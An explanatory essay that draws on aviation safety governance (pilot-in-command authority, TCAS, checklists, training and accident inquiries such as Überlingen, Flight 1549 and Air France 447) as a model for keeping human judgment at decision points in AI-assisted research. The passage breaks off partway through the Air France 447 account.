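# Aviation safety governance as a model for AI-assisted research: keeping human judgment at decision points

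## What is being proposed when AI agents in research are compared to aircraft?

Aviation safety governance is the laws, training, written procedures and inquiries that countries and airlines use to keep commercial flying safe. Much of it developed alongside automation. Machines now do most of the steering on an airliner, but two trained people still sit at the controls. One of them is the pilot in command, who is legally responsible for the flight and has final authority over it. Dashun Wang (2026) suggests that scientists should take the same position towards artificial intelligence in *AI Agents are 'Aeroplanes for the Mind'*, a three-page comment in the journal Nature. Wang is a professor at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management who studies how science works. His comment is about AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks using tools such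 as databases and code.

### From bicycle to aeroplane

In the early 1980s Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, called the computer "a bicycle for our minds". He was thinking of a Scientific American graphic showing that a human on a bicycle uses energy more efficiently than any animal. Wang compares AI agents to aircraft instead. He writes that the agents speed people up even more than bicycles do but are "harder to control", and that mistakes with them can have huge consequences.

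In Kellogg Insight's *Aeroplanes for the mind* (2026), a newsletter from his school, Wang explains that a bicycle crash does mostly local harm, while an aeroplane crash can be catastrophic for everyone on board and often does damage on the ground as well. In the worst airline accident of 2025, an Air India Boeing 787 lost power after take-off from Ahmedabad and crashed, killing all but one of the 242 people on board and 19 people on the ground, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. In research, the people on the ground would be those who never ran the agent but built on its results. "Fast science without reflection risks converging on mistakes at scale," Wang says.

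As a remedy, Wang proposes that the researcher act as pilot in command, assisted by a crew of agents. He draws on his team's experience building such a crew, a research system named SciSciGPT. He wants platforms that preserve "creativity, responsibility and surprise" rather than automate research completely.

The comparison is inconsistent because the comment's title likens AI agents to aeroplanes, while the pilot-in-command arrangement treats them as crew. Aviation treats aircraft and crew very differently. A manufacturer demonstrates an aircraft type to a regulator, and every later copy should behave much like the one that passed. Crew members train, sit examinations and can object to the captain's plan. An AI agent resembles both in some ways. Its developer can release thousands of identical copies, as with an aircraft, but the agent also interprets instructions and proposes courses of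 action, as a first officer might. Anyone borrowing from aviation has to decide, for each rule, which of the two an agent resembles more.

### What AI agents now do in research

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes an agent as a system based on a large language model, with a goal and the tools to pursue it. The agent breaks the goal into steps, runs several processes in parallel, queries databases or writes code, and corrects some of its own errors.

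*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Arai, 2026) describes an October 2026 physics experiment in a laboratory where AI agents assess one another's work and can stop or redirect an investigation. The agents studied quantum spins in diamond, which behave like tiny magnets and respond to microwave pulses. They worked out the smallest number of calibration settings needed to predict how the spins respond to a certain family of pulse sequences. They checked the derivation by computer, then designed experiments to distinguish between competing predictions.

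The first experiment agreed with the theory, but repeated reference measurements showed that the signal had been drifting while the agents collected the data. The agents treated the result as inconclusive and revised the measurement protocol without loosening the acceptance criteria. The second experiment met those criteria and supported the theory.

That moment after the first experiment was a decision point, a step at which work should not continue until someone with authority has chosen to continue, change or stop it. In Arai's laboratory the agents made the choice, and they seem to have made it well. So the pilot-in-command proposal is a claim about who ought to hold that authority, even where a machine can exercise it, and not simply a description of what is technically necessary.

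The diamond experiment is not an isolated case. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that joins language models to a robot laboratory named Eve. The system identifies questions about brewer's yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the results, with minimal human intervention. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a larger project, in which 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. The humans set up the hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit the papers.

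The evidence is mixed for one possible defense of human command, that experienced scientists choose better than agents do. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford University, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He picked two candidates based on his own reading and decades of expertise, and Co-Scientist, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his picks showed any benefit, while two of the agent's blocked the scarring. This is one case, which Google DeepMind chose to report about its own product, but it is enough to show that the human in charge will sometimes be the weaker judge.

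The comparison is stronger on accountability. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* argues that agents lack the moral capacities authorship requires, so the human authors must answer for the work and oversee the agents carefully. It also warns that scientists may be tempted to delegate too much. This responsibility is the closest research has to that of a pilot in command, though it is an ethical duty and lacks the legal force of a captain's authority. *Autonomous scientific discovery*, a survey of the field by Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), reaches a similar division of labour, in which AI handles large-scale exploration and execution while human researchers remain central to framing problems, critical judgment and accountability.

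There are good reasons to expect that errors now spread further. Agents make it easy to produce many ideas, but laboratory tests are still slow, so unchecked claims can pile up. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead the work on Co-Scientist, told Google DeepMind that one invented claim deep inside an output can invalidate all of it. Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that AI tools can leave researchers believing they understand more than they do, and can push a field towards a "monoculture" that is more vulnerable to error. About two thirds of the 936 agents ran on a single family of models, Anthropic's Claude, so a blind spot in that family could affect hundreds of studies at once.

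However, Maier notes that in the first laboratory of the same project, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours. But most of the experiments there trained or probed language models of modest size, and anyone can check those results by running the code, unlike results from a cell culture.

### Who does what in airline flying

An airliner's cockpit has two pilots. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or by giving instructions to the automation. The pilot monitoring watches that path and the instruments, usually handles the radio, and speaks up when something departs from the plan. Crews commonly swap these jobs from one flight to the next, but the captain remains pilot in command even when the first officer is flying.

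The autopilot and the flight management computer do much of the routine work of flying. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold the height, heading or path the crew has selected. The flight management computer stores the route and calculates the path and speeds along it, using data such as the aircraft's weight and the wind, and the autopilot can then follow the result. Neither system can check whether the route leads where the passengers want to go. If a pilot enters the wrong waypoint, the automation will accurately follow the wrong route, so the other pilot checks the entry.

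Several organisations with separate jobs stand behind the crew. The manufacturer designs the aircraft and must show a regulator that the design meets safety standards. The airline trains its crews, maintains its aircraft and issues standard procedures, which are fixed, written ways of doing recurring tasks. The regulator (in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration) approves designs, licenses pilots, and certifies and inspects airlines. Another body, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, investigates why accidents happen. In an independent investigation, this body neither ran nor regulated the flight, and it aims to prevent a repeat rather than assign blame. Like Wang, Carl Macrae thinks AI could use something similar, and in *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* he asks what the governance of AI safety needs to learn from air crash investigators.

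The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency through which 193 countries agree on standards for these arrangements. It also audits whether each country has the laws, inspectors and technical expertise to oversee its airlines. Many fall short in practice, and the worldwide average score in 2025 was 69 per cent. The weakest areas were fixing safety problems that authorities had already identified, keeping enough qualified staff, and carrying out inspections.

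Aviation relies largely on four practices to keep human judgment in the system. Training prepares crews for the job, including the parts that automation usually handles. Examinations test whether they can still do it. Short written checklists let them confirm that they have done the critical steps. Accident investigations lead to changes for everyone else.

### The safety record

Wang's warning is based on how severe air crashes can be, but his remedy is appealing because airlines rarely have them. In 2025, ICAO counted 85 accidents on about 38 million scheduled commercial flights by aeroplanes weighing over 5,700 kilograms, a rate of 2.2 per million departures, down from 2.6 in 2024. Only four of the accidents were fatal, or roughly one for every nine million departures. Deaths rose from 296 in 2024 to 387 in 2025, including 260 from the Ahmedabad crash.

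The International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026), which represents over 370 airlines, gives a lower figure for the same year: 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights, or 1.32 per million. The gap is at least partly due to different definitions. IATA generally counts a non-fatal accident only if the aircraft is beyond repair or has major structural damage that costs more than $1 million, or 10% of its insured value, to repair. But IATA also includes some charter flights that fall outside ICAO's scheduled services, which may be why it lists eight fatal accidents and ICAO lists four.

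Accident rates vary widely by region. Over the five years to 2025, IATA puts the rate at 9.37 per million flights for African airlines and 1.11 for European ones. Part of the gap comes from Africa's greater use of turboprops, which have more accidents in general, but the rates for jets alone are still 5.37 and 1.16. Airlines on both continents buy their jets from much the same manufacturers, so much of the difference must come from things other than aircraft design, such as maintenance, airports, training and oversight. The figures can't show which of these matters most, and the African jet rate is based on only about three accidents a year. But they are evidence against the idea that automation alone made flying safe.

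IATA's figures also exclude test flights, in which crews fly a new or changed aircraft to find out how it behaves, and ICAO's rate covers only scheduled services. The safety record that makes aviation attractive as a model therefore comes from routine flights in types of aircraft that other people had already tested.

### A known task and a known outcome

A scheduled flight from Delhi to London repeats a task that crews have done thousands of times. Everyone involved knows beforehand what the correct outcome is and can tell afterwards whether it happened. This makes it possible to write down the procedure, test pilots on it, and recognise a departure from it as a mistake.

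Research often has neither a known task nor a known outcome. When the first diamond experiment agreed with the theory, the agents had no reference answer to compare it with and had to judge from the drifting signal whether the agreement meant anything. Wang himself calls research "a journey into the unknown" in which failures are frequent. A laboratory has to accept a frequency of failure that an airline would not, because a failed experiment may be the only way to learn that an idea was wrong.

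The difficulty doesn't apply equally to everything scientists do. Calibrating an instrument or merging three datasets is a recurring task with a recognisable right result, and aviation's methods might carry over with little change. Parts of mathematics have an even clearer standard, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. The difficulty arises when scientists choose which question to ask or decide that an odd result deserves another month of work.

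Present agents also look weakest in those places. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents in the 35-laboratory project produced rigorous research that was less novel than human work and still needed human guidance. Developers can't easily fix this by tuning. Agents tuned for caution tend to drift towards what is safe and already known, according to Google DeepMind, and agents tuned for originality are more likely to go astray. Airline procedures strongly favour caution, which is right for airlines because flights should be predictable, but Wang lists surprise alongside responsibility among the things to preserve.

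## Which decisions does an airline crew still make, and which has it given up?

The pilot in command has very wide legal powers but uses few of them on an ordinary flight. *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, gives the pilot final authority over the flight. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may also depart from any of the general flying rules as far as the emergency requires, but must send the regulator a written report if asked. A rule for US airlines, in the 2014 edition of the Code, also gives the captain full control over the other crew members' duties, including duties the captain isn't licensed to perform.

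Airlines, manufacturers and regulators have taken many choices away from crews or settled them before the flight. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each function separately, from not at all to completely. An earlier scale by Sheridan and William Verplank ranked whole systems on ten levels, from a computer that gives no help to one that acts and ignores the human. A single ranking fits an airliner badly because its functions are automated to different degrees. The system that warns of high ground ahead gathers and analyses information by itself, but the pilot decides to climb. The autopilot steers, but the crew chooses the route.

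### Take-off

If an engine fails while an airliner is accelerating along the runway, the captain can brake or carry on, and the wrong choice can kill everyone on board. Crews make most of this decision before takeoff by calculating a speed called V1 from the aircraft's weight, the wind, the temperature, and the length and condition of the runway. V1 is the highest speed at which the pilot can start braking and still stop on the runway. It must also be high enough that an aircraft that loses one engine just before V1 can still take off safely on the remaining power.

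During the take-off run, the pilot monitoring or a recorded voice calls out "V1". The captain then usually takes a hand off the thrust levers, which control engine power, to avoid pulling them back by reflex. So much is decided in advance because deliberating uses up runway. At 140 knots, a fairly typical V1, an aircraft covers about 72 metres every second, so a captain who spent five seconds weighing the options would use up 360 metres.

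The captain still has to judge whether a problem is serious enough to stop for, though airlines usually narrow this choice too. Above 80 or 100 knots, their crews stop only for a short list of reasons, such as an engine failure, a fire, or a belief that the aircraft cannot fly. That last reason can apply even after V1. In March 2017, a chartered MD-83 carrying the University of Michigan's basketball team reached take-off speed at Willow Run airport, but its nose would not come up because high winds had jammed part of the tail while it was parked. The captain braked well above V1, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, but everyone survived. V1 is calculated on the assumption that the aircraft can fly, and only the crew could discover that this aircraft could not.

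### A landing rule that most crews break

An approach is stabilised if, by a certain height, the aircraft is on the correct path to the runway, at the correct speed and rate of descent, with its wheels and flaps set for landing. Flight Safety Foundation guidelines set this height at 1,000 feet above the ground in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. If the aircraft is outside any of these limits at that height, most airlines require the crew to go around, or climb away and try again. This should be an easier decision than stopping at V1, because the crew has more time, the limits are mostly numbers on the instruments, and going around is a normal manoeuvre.

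Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report to the Foundation, cite earlier studies in which 3.5 to 4 per cent of approaches were unstable, and 95 to 97 per cent of those crews landed anyway. Crews can follow the rule to go around, since a couple of airlines reported compliance close to 100 per cent.

To find out why crews continue, the project surveyed 2,340 pilots about their most recent unstable approach. Some had both landed from one and gone around in the previous five years, and the researchers randomly assigned these pilots to recall one kind of event or the other. This made it less likely that the answers would differ only because cautious pilots go around more. Those recalling a go-around rated the risk at 4.2 on average on a six-point scale, and those recalling a landing rated it at 2.4. Across the whole survey, 56 per cent of pilots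 describing a go-around remembered someone in the cockpit prompting it, compared with 13 per cent of those describing a landing. Fewer than half of the pilots who landed said their company reprimanded people for landing from an unstable approach.

These accounts are from memory, and a pilot who landed safely may remember the danger as smaller than it seemed at the time. But the pilots who landed also tended to agree later that they had made the wrong decision, which is hard to explain as self-justification.

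Breaking the rule usually has mild consequences. If the same rates applied to the roughly 38 million scheduled flights of 2025, crews would have landed from an unstable approach between 1.2 and 1.5 million times, in a year with 85 accidents of all kinds. A pilot who lands this way will almost certainly avoid an accident and will be more inclined to do it again. The rule may also be stricter than it needs to be. Pilots in the survey thought they should be on the right path by about 800 feet, but could safely correct their speed and rate of descent as late as 500 feet. Going around also carries risks. Crews reported that one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits.

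Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around could prevent 54 per cent of all accidents, which is probably too high. They multiply the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing, 65 per cent, by the share of those that going around could prevent, 83 per cent. In their summary, however, the 83 per cent applies only to runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the end or side of the runway, and these make up about a third of all accidents. They also cite an analysis in which more than 80 per cent of all approach and landing accidents were preventable, but they concede that such studies are somewhat subjective. Just over half of the landing excursions also followed fully stable approaches, so a check at 1,000 feet would not have caught them.

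Even if the benefit is much smaller, the survey suggests that writing decision points into a procedure is not enough to preserve human judgment. The airlines had defined the point, the limits and the required action, but crews continued past it because neither they nor their managers treated it as a real choice. The report recommends that managers set targets for compliance and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. It also recommends automatic alerts and calls that pilots must make on every approach. Requiring a call every time makes silence a sign that something is wrong, whereas if pilots speak only when there is a problem, silence may mean either that all is well or that a junior first officer was afraid to contradict the captain.

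The other main suggestion is to give crews a little more discretion. An airline might normally require the wheels to touch down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway, but let the crew agree on ten if the runway is long and dry. Pilots might follow a rule more willingly if it takes account of conditions they can see for themselves. They would need to agree to the exception before the descent, when they are not yet trying to rescue a bad approach.

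### Why crews obey a machine over a controller

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, usually called TCAS, which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft to calculate whether any is a threat. If one is, the system instructs the crew, by voice and on a display, to climb or descend. When both aircraft have the equipment, the two systems coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The system gathers and analyses the information and chooses the manoeuvre, and the pilots carry it out.

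On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev 154 with 60 passengers were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Zurich controller responsible for both noticed the conflict too late. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, used the flight recorders to reconstruct the last minute in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

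The controller told the Tupolev crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, as the crew began to comply, TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. A copilot sitting behind the Tupolev's two pilots pointed out the instruction to climb. "He is guiding us down," the captain replied, meaning the controller. The controller then repeated his instruction and said the Boeing was ahead to the right, when it was on the left. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS told the Tupolev crew to climb faster, and the copilot spoke up again. The Boeing crew had followed their TCAS instruction, so both aircraft were descending when they collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

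The Tupolev crew's choice to obey the controller was not foolish in itself, since the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The crews could have avoided a collision if both had obeyed the controller or both had obeyed TCAS, but the Tupolev crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing crew obeyed TCAS. Among the causes, the BFU lists international, national, manufacturers' and airlines' rules on TCAS that were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". It also blames the air navigation company's managers, who for years had let one of two controllers rest during quiet nights.

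There are two reasons for everyone to follow TCAS. According to the trade publication FlightGlobal, a controller's radar updates more slowly and is less accurate than the onboard system, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. The controller also cannot see which commands TCAS has given unless a crew reports them. *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA* quotes the European rule that a crew's response must "never be in a sense opposite" to the system's command. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had given similar advice since the early 1990s, as it notes in *Responding to a TCAS resolution advisory (RA)*. The rule therefore existed before Überlingen, but its value depended on crews from every country following it.

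The current US guidance, the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), advises pilots to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. Warnings of a stall, dangerous wind or high ground take priority. A crew may refuse a command if following it would endanger the aircraft, or if they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it, though the FAA warns that crews can easily watch the wrong aircraft. On some aircraft the autopilot can now fly the manoeuvre, while the pilots watch it and disconnect it if it goes wrong.

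The FAA adds that none of this reduces the crew's authority or responsibility. That is legally correct, but in practice pilots have given up nearly all of the choice, because even good judgment becomes dangerous when another crew is relying on them to do something else.

### Limits built into the controls

On older airliners, cables or hydraulic links connect the pilot's controls to movable surfaces on the wings and tail. On fly-by-wire aircraft, the controls send electrical signals to computers, which calculate how far to move the surfaces. This lets the manufacturer set limits on what the pilot can do. The most important limit is on the angle at which the wing meets the air, because if it becomes too steep, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift.

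Airbus makes its limits firm. While the system is working normally, an A320 won't exceed its maximum wing angle or bank more than 67 degrees, however hard the pilot pulls or pushes. On the fly-by-wire Boeing 777 and 787, the controls resist as the aircraft nears a limit, but a pilot who uses enough force can go past it. (Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down repeatedly against the pilots' efforts, so the company has not always left the last word to the crew.)

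A firm limit is most useful when there is no time for delicate flying. A pilot about to hit a hillside can pull the stick all the way back and trust the computers to prevent a stall. Boeing's approach allows for emergencies its engineers did not foresee. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and the crew pulled out with roughly twice the force the airframe was supposed to take. The dive and recovery tore off parts of the tail, but the aircraft landed and everyone survived. However, firm limits might have prevented the dive. Modern aircraft from both companies crash too rarely for accident records to show which approach is better.

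### US Airways flight 1549

Flight 1549 shows what a crew can do when the procedures don't fit. On 15 January 2009, the Airbus A320 hit a flock of Canada geese soon after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport and lost almost all power in both engines. The plane climbed no higher than about 3,060 feet. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, took over the controls from the first officer and landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the birds struck. All 155 people on board survived, five with serious injuries.

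The crew used the airline's checklist for the failure of both engines, the closest one available. Airbus had designed the three-page checklist for failures above 20,000 feet, where aircraft spend most of their time and crews have longer to work. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines and never reached the part about landing on water, according to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010). Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that generates electricity, before the checklist called for it. This kept the computers' stall protection working. The crew would not have reached that step in time if they had followed the checklist in order.

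Investigators later used a simulator to test whether he could have returned to an airport. Of 15 usable attempts from just before the loss of power, eight ended in a successful landing at LaGuardia or at Teterboro in New Jersey. The pilots in those eight knew in advance what would happen and turned towards the airport immediately. In the only run that allowed 35 seconds for the crew to recognise the problem and choose a response, the pilot did not reach the airport.

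*A final look at Flight 1549* (MPR News, 2010) reports that Airbus argued a return to one LaGuardia runway was technically feasible but that the pilots had decided correctly. One delayed run is weak evidence that a return was impossible. The stronger argument for landing in the river is that nearly half the attempts to return failed even with perfect foresight, and in a real failed attempt the aircraft could have crashed in Manhattan. Sullenberger said that turning back would have been "an irrevocable choice, eliminating all other options". The NTSB concluded that landing in the river gave those on board the best chance of survival.

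His flying was imperfect. During the last 200 feet he was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that leaves a proper margin above a stall, partly because of stress and workload. The aircraft had a spoken warning for low speed, but warnings about the ground took priority and silenced it. The aircraft hit the water while descending at 12.5 feet per second, compared with the 3.5 that Airbus had assumed when it certified the design for water landings. The limits in the controls guarded against a stall while he was flying too slowly, but they also softened his final attempts to raise the nose, which may have made the impact harder. The NTSB attributes much of the good outcome to luck, including calm water, good visibility and nearby ferries.

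One famous success is also a poor guide to how crews usually perform without a suitable procedure. The same report cites NASA research on voluntarily reported incidents. Crews handled more than 86 per cent of "textbook" emergencies well, meaning those with a good checklist, but only about 7 per cent of the others. Voluntary reports are not a fair sample of all emergencies, and the non-textbook ones were probably harder. Still, the gap is too wide to expect an experienced person to improvise well whenever no procedure fits. That person is still worth having there because otherwise there may be no response at all. The NTSB later recommended that manufacturers write a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude, so that future crews would have less to improvise.

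### What automation gained

Airbus sorts jet airliners into four generations. The first were the early jets of the 1950s and 1960s, and the second had better autopilots. The third added screens, computers that manage the route and, later, better warnings of high ground. The fourth, which began with the A320 in 1988, has fly-by-wire controls with built-in limits. In Airbus's statistics, each generation has had fewer fatal accidents per flight than the one before.

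Automation doesn't explain all of the improvement in safety, because engines, weather forecasting, air traffic control and training improved over the same decades. Comparing third- and fourth-generation jets in the same years is fairer, and the newer jets still have better safety records, particularly in avoiding accidents in which the crew loses control. But newer jets may fly more often for airlines with the money to train crews and maintain aircraft well, and Airbus, which introduced the fourth generation, has an interest in the result.

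Automation probably brought much of its safety gain without taking decisions from the crew. A moving map or a warning of high ground gathers and analyzes information, and the pilot still decides what to do. The limits in fly-by-wire controls do take away some choices, such as stalling the airliner, but pilots rarely want to make them. Automation's drawbacks, including the gradual loss of manual skill among pilots who rarely fly by hand, are harder to see in accident rates.

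### One pilot in the cruise

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied two ways to fly airliners with fewer pilots at the controls. Under "extended minimum-crew operations", one pilot would be alone at the controls during the cruise, when the aircraft is level and automation does nearly all the steering. Under single-pilot operations, which would come later if at all, one person would fly from departure to arrival. Both would have to be at least as safe as today's two-pilot flights.

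In 2025, EASA concluded that with today's cockpits nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot is as safe as two, even during the cruise. Its five main concerns were detecting that the lone pilot has become incapacitated, fatigue and drowsiness, grogginess in a pilot called back from rest, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and physiological needs such as using the toilet. Four of the five are about the human body rather than the quality of anyone's decisions, so better automation of the flying would do little about them. A lone pilot may have nothing to do for hours, but if that pilot falls asleep, nobody in the cockpit is awake to respond when something goes wrong.

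The result surprised few people in the industry. EASA had already said that cockpits would need to change first, as AIN reported in *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). That January it had postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, 2025). The finding means that supporters of the change have to show that it is safe, which they have not done. It doesn't prove that a single pilot would be less safe.

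Pilots' unions took the finding as a victory. FLYER magazine reported that the European Cockpit Association said the finding "could not be clearer" and that the idea had stalled for now. According to AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025), the pause followed strong opposition from unions such as the Air Line Pilots Association in the United States, and Airbus will probably continue its research. Both sides have money at stake, since the unions represent pilots whose jobs would disappear and a manufacturer could sell airlines an aircraft that needs fewer pilots.

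EASA is still open to a "smart cockpit" that would reduce the workload and monitor whether the pilot is awake and well. It wants airlines to use the new equipment on ordinary two-pilot flights first, and will consider removing one pilot only if data from those flights show a safety benefit.

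## Do training and examinations keep pilots able to take over from automation?

Keeping two pilots in the cockpit helps in an emergency only if they can still do the work that automation normally does. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why that ability is hard to maintain. The short paper, by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, is mostly about industrial plants but also draws on aircraft.

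She argues that designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the remaining tasks, which usually include taking over when something goes wrong. But people lose physical skills they don't use, so an operator who has spent years watching a machine may handle the controls like a beginner. Takeovers also tend to happen when the process is behaving strangely, which is when the operator needs more skill than usual.

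Knowledge fades in a similar way. Operators remember best what they use often, and they learn how a system behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing the results. They also need to know what the system is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually run plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automation has no time to do this.

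Watching the machine closely does little to solve the problem. Bainbridge calls the job left to the person "very boring but very responsible", and cites research in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happens. A computer may also weigh more factors, and weigh them faster, than a person can check.

She suggests giving operators a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, practice in a simulator. Unforeseen faults can't be simulated, so she wants training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than set responses to particular faults. Her "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. She also mentions a concern that the first people who monitored these systems relied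 on skills from years of manual work, and that their successors would never acquire those skills.

Bainbridge based this claim on reasoning and a handful of earlier studies. Airlines are a good place to test it because they have automated heavily, examine their pilots regularly and can measure flying precisely in a simulator. Deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task, may also affect doctors and researchers who use AI, but pilots have faced the risk for longer.

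### Licences and checks

An airline captain needs an airline transport pilot licence, which requires a written examination, a flight test and, in the United States, normally 1,500 hours of flying. Captains also need a separate qualification, called a type rating, for each airliner model or group of similar models they fly. To earn one, pilots train in classrooms and simulators and then pass a test. They then fly passengers under the supervision of an experienced captain.

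The checks continue throughout a pilot's career. Under the standard US rules, captains go to the simulator every six months for a check or training, and first officers at least once a year. European airlines generally check all their pilots every six months. Pilots also have a line check, usually once a year, in which an examiner rides along on an ordinary flight and watches how the crew works. Regulators may allow different intervals at airlines with their own approved training programmes.

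*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, includes the training record of one Air France captain. He had a training session and a check on consecutive days in October 2008, and another of each in April 2009. His most recent line check was in July 2008. In January 2007 an examiner tested him after his line training on the Airbus A330 and judged him unfit. He passed a month later, after more training.

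Examiners compare a pilot's flying with the regulator's written limits. For a US airline licence, a pilot on a precision approach must stay within five knots of the target speed and keep the needles that show the correct path within a quarter of their full range. In the simulator, the examiner can make an engine fail at V1 and see whether the pilot keeps the aircraft straight, climbs at the right speed and runs the right checklist. Examiners also assess how the crew communicates and shares the work, but these assessments depend more on opinion.

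Examiners can grade pilots because the standard of correct flying changes slowly. The right response to an engine failure at V1 changes little from year to year, so examiners can set the same problem for thousands of pilots and recognise a poor response. But Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, warn that different instructors can rate the same performance differently, and recommend using measurements where possible.

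Pilots can also rehearse for a test that stays the same. Experts from the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and pilots' unions interviewed trainers about manual flying for the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). Many trainers thought the regular checks didn't test it enough. The hand-flown exercises were so familiar that a pilot could do well in them without much skill outside them.

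Pilots can also avoid some of the manual flying during evaluations. A pilot who conducts evaluations for the FAA reports that most candidates "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to reduce the chance of a mistake, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit of the agency by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General. The audit also cites a NASA experiment in which pilots faced abnormal events first in the predictable form that airlines use for training, and then less predictably, as on a real flight. What the pilots had practised did not always carry over to the less predictable events.

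### Crew resource management

Skilled pilots can still crash if they don't share what they know. On 28 December 1978, United Airlines flight 173 was approaching Portland, Oregon, when its crew heard a loud thump as the wheels came down, and the cockpit lights did not confirm that all the wheels had locked. The captain circled for about an hour while the crew worked on the problem and prepared the cabin for an emergency landing. The first officer and the flight engineer both mentioned the fuel, but neither told him plainly that they had to land at once. The DC-8 ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb about six miles from the airport, killing ten of the 189 people on board.

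The NTSB blamed the captain for failing to monitor the fuel and to respond to his crew's remarks about it. It also criticised the other two crew members for either not grasping how serious the situation was or not making this clear to him. It recommended that airlines teach captains to involve their crews in decisions and teach other crew members to be more assertive.

NASA researchers found that many accidents came from poor leadership, communication and decision-making among crews who were able to fly well, and NASA held a workshop on the problem in June 1979. United began a training programme in 1981, and other airlines followed. The training, now called crew resource management, teaches crews to share information, speak up and use everyone's knowledge. In a typical course, crews do classroom work, solve a problem together in a simulated flight, and then discuss with an instructor how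 they did it.

There is good evidence that the training changes what crews do. In 2001 Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of it and found that crews generally liked it, learned from it and behaved differently afterwards. But the reviewers could not tell whether it had made flying safer. Accidents are too rare for most airlines to compare their records before and after a course, and airlines introduced the training while they were also getting better aircraft and warning systems. Almost every airline now provides it, so researchers have no untrained group to compare with. Still, it is reasonable to think that a more outspoken crew would have saved flight 173.

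The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General visited nine US airlines, eight of which used the training to teach pilots to monitor the aircraft and each other. However, a 2014 industry report had found that such courses gave little guidance on how to divide attention among several tasks.

### Air France flight 447

The captain who failed and then passed his A330 test was in command of Air France flight 447, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with 228 people on board. At about 2:02 a.m. universal time on 1 June 2009, he left the cockpit to rest. Two copilots remained at the controls, with the one in the right-hand seat flying, as the plane headed into a region of tropical storms at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic.

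At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the small tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The flight computers switched to a mode without the firm stall protection an Airbus normally has. The copilot who was flying said "I have the controls" and raised the nose, which reached 11 degrees within about ten seconds. A stall warning sounded briefly.

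The other copilot noticed that they had lost the speed readings, then that they were climbing, and told his colleague several times to descend. The copilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb. The left-hand speed display was correct again after 29 seconds.

At 2:10:51 the stall warning came back and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The copilot who was flying applied full thrust and kept raising the nose, and the aircraft reached about 38,000 feet before it began to fall. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the pilots never mentioned the warning or the stall. At 2:11:37 the other copilot took control, but the first took it back almost immediately without saying so.

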